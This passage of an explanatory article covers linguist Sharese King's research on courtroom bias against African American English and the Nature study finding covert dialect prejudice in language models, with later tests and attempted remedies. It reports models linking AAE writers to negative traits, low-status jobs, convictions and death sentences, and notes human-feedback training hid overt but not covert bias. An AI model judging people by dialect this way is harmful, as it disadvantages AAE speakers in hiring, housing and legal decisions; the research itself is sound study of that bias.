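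Lawyers can also make a witness look unreliable by interrupting or rephrasing her answers. King has criticized the prosecutor in the Zimmerman trial for adding "pardon my language" when he repeated Jeantel's quotations to her, which suggested to the jury that his own witness was speaking inappropriately. In the cases that King and Jacobs worked on, lawyers asked Black women more yes-or-no questions than they asked other witnesses. Research from the 1970s found that when a witness gives short, fragmented answers instead of telling a story, jurors tend to think the lawyer doubts her competence.

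King and Jacobs recommend that judges tell juries that no dialect is more correct than another and that a speaker's dialect is no measure of credibility. They also want courts to record all criminal trials so that researchers can check what people said. At the time of their writing, only 14 states regularly did so.

Their examples come from well-known trials and from cases they worked on, some with King as a paid consultant, so the examples cannot show how common these practices are. Lawyers also have legitimate reasons to describe a suspect's body, and the act exempts racially neutral physical descriptions. Researchers could test the argument by comparing how often prosecutors repeat such details about Black and white defendants in similar cases.

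The act is also limited to protecting people accused of crimes. In the Zimmerman trial, the accused was the man who shot Martin, so a Florida version would have done little for Jeantel, who testified for the prosecution.

### Emergency calls, a book and public writing

King is a co-investigator on a study of how race and other factors affect the categories that call-takers assign to 911 calls. S. Rebecca Neusteter and Harold Pollack lead the project. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, awarded it about $500,000 in 2023, according to King's curriculum vitae. The team does not appear to have published any results yet.

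The same document lists a book in preparation for Oxford University Press, *Talkin' Back or Talkin' Black?*, on how people construct race and racism in legal interactions. It was still in preparation in August 2024 and does not seem to have come out since.

King also writes and speaks for the public. In 2020 she and Katherine Kinzler wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that bias against AAE is a pillar of American racism. In 2024 she spoke at a White House workshop on discrimination and hate crimes. In *Language Bias on Trial* (2025), an essay for a Fordham University project, she explains the Jeantel case to general readers and asks them to think about how they judge other people's speech. She argues that the jury largely ignored Jeantel because of how she spoke. The trial alone can't support a claim that strong, because the insult offended most of the jurors and the acoustics were poor.

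## The study of dialect prejudice in language models

After a decade of research on how people judge Black speech, King helped to test whether AI has learned the same prejudices. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 28 August 2024) examined language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict words. The models were more likely to describe writers of AAE than writers of SAE with insulting adjectives, assign them low-status jobs and find them guilty of crimes, although the prompts did not state the writer's race.

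King had given a talk on race and technology at the MIT Media Lab in 2020. Her three co-authors all had ties to Stanford, where she had earned her doctorate. Dan Jurafsky and Pratyusha Ria Kalluri worked there, and Valentin Hofmann of the Allen Institute for AI did part of the research there. According to the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), all four designed the study and wrote the paper. Hofmann ran the experiments and analysed the data, and he and King were the corresponding authors. (King's 2024 workshop slides credit this research to Samantha Jacobs by mistake.)

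The four researchers cite the alibi experiment as evidence of a human prejudice that models could have learned from text. In the preprint, they cited the 2022 version as finding that listeners thought the AAE speaker less trustworthy and more working-class, but the students in that experiment had rated the two recordings alike on both points. In *Nature*, they cite the 2024 experiment instead.

### Matched Guise Probing

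The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique to text. They took 2,019 AAE tweets that an earlier team had paired with SAE translations. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to different next words, such as "lazy" or "brilliant". They used nine prompts because small changes in wording can alter a model's predictions.

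The score for a word is the average, over all pairs of tweets, of

log [ p(word | AAE text) / p(word | SAE text) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the AAE tweet and 0.002 after the SAE tweet. The ratio is 2, and the pair's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.69. A pair with the probabilities reversed would score −0.69, and the two pairs would average to zero. A positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE.

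Dividing one probability by the other removes the effect of how common a word is in general, but the resulting score doesn't show how likely the model is to use the word. Probabilities of 0.000004 and 0.000002 would give a score of 0.69, the same as any pair in which the first is twice the second, even though the model would almost never produce "lazy" for either writer.

The researchers also compared a total of 2,000 unpaired AAE and SAE tweets. This comparison is more realistic because people who write in different dialects often write about different things, but it also means that a tweet's subject can affect the score.

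Even the paired tweets do not always match in meaning. One translator turned "I'm finna go to sleep" into "I am finally going to sleep", misunderstanding "finna", the word that the police transcriber had misheard as "fit to". Another tweet contains the N-word, which its translation replaces with "guy", so a model could react to that word rather than to the grammar of AAE.

### Stereotypes from the 1930s

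The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933, in which Americans picked the five words that best described an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues could use only 37 of the 84 words, because the method works only with words that are a single unit in every model's vocabulary. They tested 12 model versions: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

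| Source | Group described | Strongest associations |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in 1933 | African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People surveyed in 2012 | African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, race named | Black people | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, race not named | Writers of AAE tweets | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

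The models' covert stereotypes agreed most with the 1933 survey and less with each later one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random ordering of the adjectives averages 0.16, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 for 1933 and 0.23 for 2012. The researchers had to leave GPT-4 out of this comparison because OpenAI reveals only its five most probable words.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The evidence that the models' associations are negative is strong, but the comparison with people is less exact. The surveys asked about African Americans as a group, while the models' scores compare AAE writers with SAE writers. The people surveyed also chose words directly, whereas an adjective can top a model's list even if the model would rarely use it.

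### Jobs and trials

The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models associated AAE least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Overall, the more strongly the models associated a job with AAE, the lower its prestige in a US survey (p < .001).

They write that this trend held for every model, though less clearly for GPT-3.5. But the preprint's table shows that the trend for GPT-3.5 alone was close to zero and not statistically significant (p = .3), partly because the model linked AAE so strongly with music and entertainment. They could not test GPT-4. The result on prestige therefore depends on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were several years old in 2024.

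The evidence on criminal trials is stronger for the newer models. In one experiment, the prompt described someone accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement and asked for a verdict. In the other, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence.

| Model | Convictions, AAE | Convictions, SAE | Death sentences, AAE | Death sentences, SAE |
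|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The relevant result is the difference in conviction rates between the dialects, not the rates themselves. A verdict counted as a conviction if the tweet raised the probability of "convicted" more than that of "acquitted", compared with a prompt without a tweet. A rate of 68.7 percent therefore does not mean that the models would convict most defendants.

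Differences in the tweets' topics may explain part of the gap in death sentences, which was 8.5 percentage points for unpaired tweets and 3 for paired ones. But they cannot explain the gap in convictions, which was wider for paired tweets (8.5 points) than for unpaired ones (2.7 points).

The models judged defendants on a single tweet, which no court would do. The researchers reply that they oppose using AI for such decisions and wanted to isolate the effect of dialect, which other evidence would have obscured. That is a good reason for the design, but the study doesn't show how much dialect would matter to a model that also had witness statements and forensic reports. The researchers also measured probabilities instead of having the models write out a verdict, partly because some models have safeguards they would have had to bypass, so an ordinary user who asked for a verdict might get a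 refusal.

### Testing other explanations

The researchers tested whether the models react badly to any unusual English. They measured stereotype strength, which is the average score of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. A stereotype strength of zero means that a text evokes the stereotype no more than SAE does.

They first tested eight features of AAE one at a time, in short pairs such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". Unlike the tweets, the pairs contain no slurs and differ only in the feature being tested. All eight features evoked the stereotype. The habitual "be" had the strongest effect (0.111) and a missing "-s" on verbs the weakest (0.013). Writing "-in" for "-ing" had an effect of 0.049, though Americans of every background pronounce words that way. King and Sumner had suspected that human listeners similarly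 attribute common pronunciations to stigmatized dialects.

Other tests compared AAE with other kinds of nonstandard text:

- **Other dialects:** Appalachian English evoked the stereotype about half as strongly as AAE (0.015 against 0.029), and Indian English had no significant effect.
- **A close relative:** "Fixin to", a Southern form of "finna", had about half the effect of "finna".
- **Random errors:** SAE tweets with scrambled letters and words also had about half the effect of AAE tweets (0.048 against 0.097), although the models found them much harder to predict.
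- **An invented error:** "He am going", which is not a feature of AAE, had no effect.

These results are good evidence that the models react to AAE in particular, though the random errors suggest that some of the effect could be a reaction to nonstandard writing in general. The researchers point out that random errors sometimes look like AAE, for example when they delete "is". They ran these tests only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so the explanation is less certain for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

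King's Rochester research also raises the question of whose AAE the tweets represent. The earlier team had chosen tweets that a statistical model rated as almost certainly AAE, a method that favors the most distinctive writing. In *Nature*, the researchers added that they focus on the dialect's most stigmatized features, which Black speakers share in cities from New York to Los Angeles, and cited King's 2020 review article. They argue that the prejudice therefore probably affects many African Americans. The effect is probably weaker for people who use few of these features, since sentences with at least three evoked the stereotype more than twice as strongly as sentences with one.

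In a *Nature* commentary on the paper, Su Lin Blodgett and Zeerak Talat warned that covert racism could harm AAE speakers when language models help to make decisions. The unpaired tweets came from a collection that a team led by Blodgett had compiled.

### Model size and human feedback

Companies usually improve models by making them larger and by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither method removed the covert prejudice.

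Larger models predicted AAE text better but tended to have stronger covert stereotypes. Stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest version of T5 to 0.113 in the largest, but hardly changed in GPT-2, from 0.087 to 0.089.

The researchers studied human feedback training by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. They rated each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very unfavorable) to 2 (very favorable).

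| Stereotypes | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | −0.22 | 1.05 | below .001 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 | .6 |

(The *Nature* version gives the first figure as positive. The preprint has the minus sign, and only the negative value fits the test statistic that both versions report.)

Human feedback thus widened the gap between what the models wrote about Black people and what they associated with AAE. The researchers also write that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was not significant (p = .3). They compared only one pair of models, which may also differ in other ways.

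King and her colleagues suggest that the prejudice comes from the models' web training text, which includes parodies of AAE. Developers filter out open racism, but their usual process doesn't target covert racism. Kalluri told Stanford's AI institute that developers seemed to have ignored the problem or been unaware of it (Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*).

### Tests of newer models

The models in the *Nature* paper date from 2023 or earlier. Later studies have found dialect prejudice in newer models, though its size depends heavily on the test.

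Abdullah and Orji (2026), two computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Canada, applied the method to housing in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They took 260 of the paired tweets, added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, assess each writer as a tenant, a neighbor and a roommate. The paper won a best paper award at AIES 2026, a conference on AI and ethics, according to Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

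AAE and Nigerian Pidgin both made negative adjectives more probable than SAE did. For neighbors, AAE made "shady" about 74 percent more probable, and Pidgin made "foreign" about 135 percent more probable. AAE increased negative associations in nine of the ten models for neighbors and in all ten for roommates.

The average effects were small, however. As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialects with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. Dialect shifted the scores only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as these preferences did. The researchers therefore rely on the consistent pattern of adjectives across models rather than the size of the effect.

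Nigerian Standard English drew fewer negative adjectives than SAE. Because Black people speak both Nigerian varieties, Abdullah and Orji conclude that a variety's prestige matters separately from race. That is plausible, but a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them. The Nigerian Standard English sentences were easier for the ten models to predict than the SAE tweets, so the models may simply have assigned fewer negative adjectives to more polished writing.

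The models also associated more negative adjectives with the varieties that were harder for them to predict. This correlation is based on only four data points, one for each variety, and the earlier test with random errors suggests the opposite.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the original 2,019 tweet pairs to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. They asked the models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the AAE tweets worse on nearly every trait. The gap usually grew when a model saw both tweets in a pair together, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses such as hiring, where a model may compare applicants directly.

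The largest gaps were in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the tweets seemed. These ratings are partly judgements of the writing, so they are weaker evidence of how a model would judge the writer's character than the adjectives in the *Nature* study.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the ratings more biased, and they present this as contradicting the *Nature* paper. The two results are compatible, because the *Nature* study named a race without showing a tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and showed the tweet. Training on human feedback may lead a model to describe Black people favorably without reducing its bias against AAE. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, 2025) likewise reports that naming a German dialect increased bias more than using it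 did. The German results also show that models can be biased against a dialect that has no link to Black speakers.

None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, so it is unclear how strong the prejudice is in the systems most people now use.

### The search for a remedy

King told her university's news office that the findings were "really a word of caution" about how people use the technology and how it might harm one group more than others. She called the prejudice "a really big problem, because we don't have a solution yet" (UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*).

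Researchers have since tried several remedies, with partial success. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with three methods that use human preferences and tested the resulting models with Matched Guise Probing. Even the overt stereotypes about African Americans remained negative on average in all of the models. Not every kind of human feedback training, therefore, produces the improvement seen from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

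Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this narrowed the gap between the ratings for about half of the traits but widened it for others, including intelligence. When the model compared two tweets, the gap grew for most traits. Instructing a model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction.

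A different method changes a model's internal calculations while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models tended to continue AAE text in SAE, especially after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Adjusting the models' internal activity towards AAE improved their match to the dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did. This could stop a chatbot from correcting its users' English, but a model that writes in AAE may still associate the dialect's speakers with crime.
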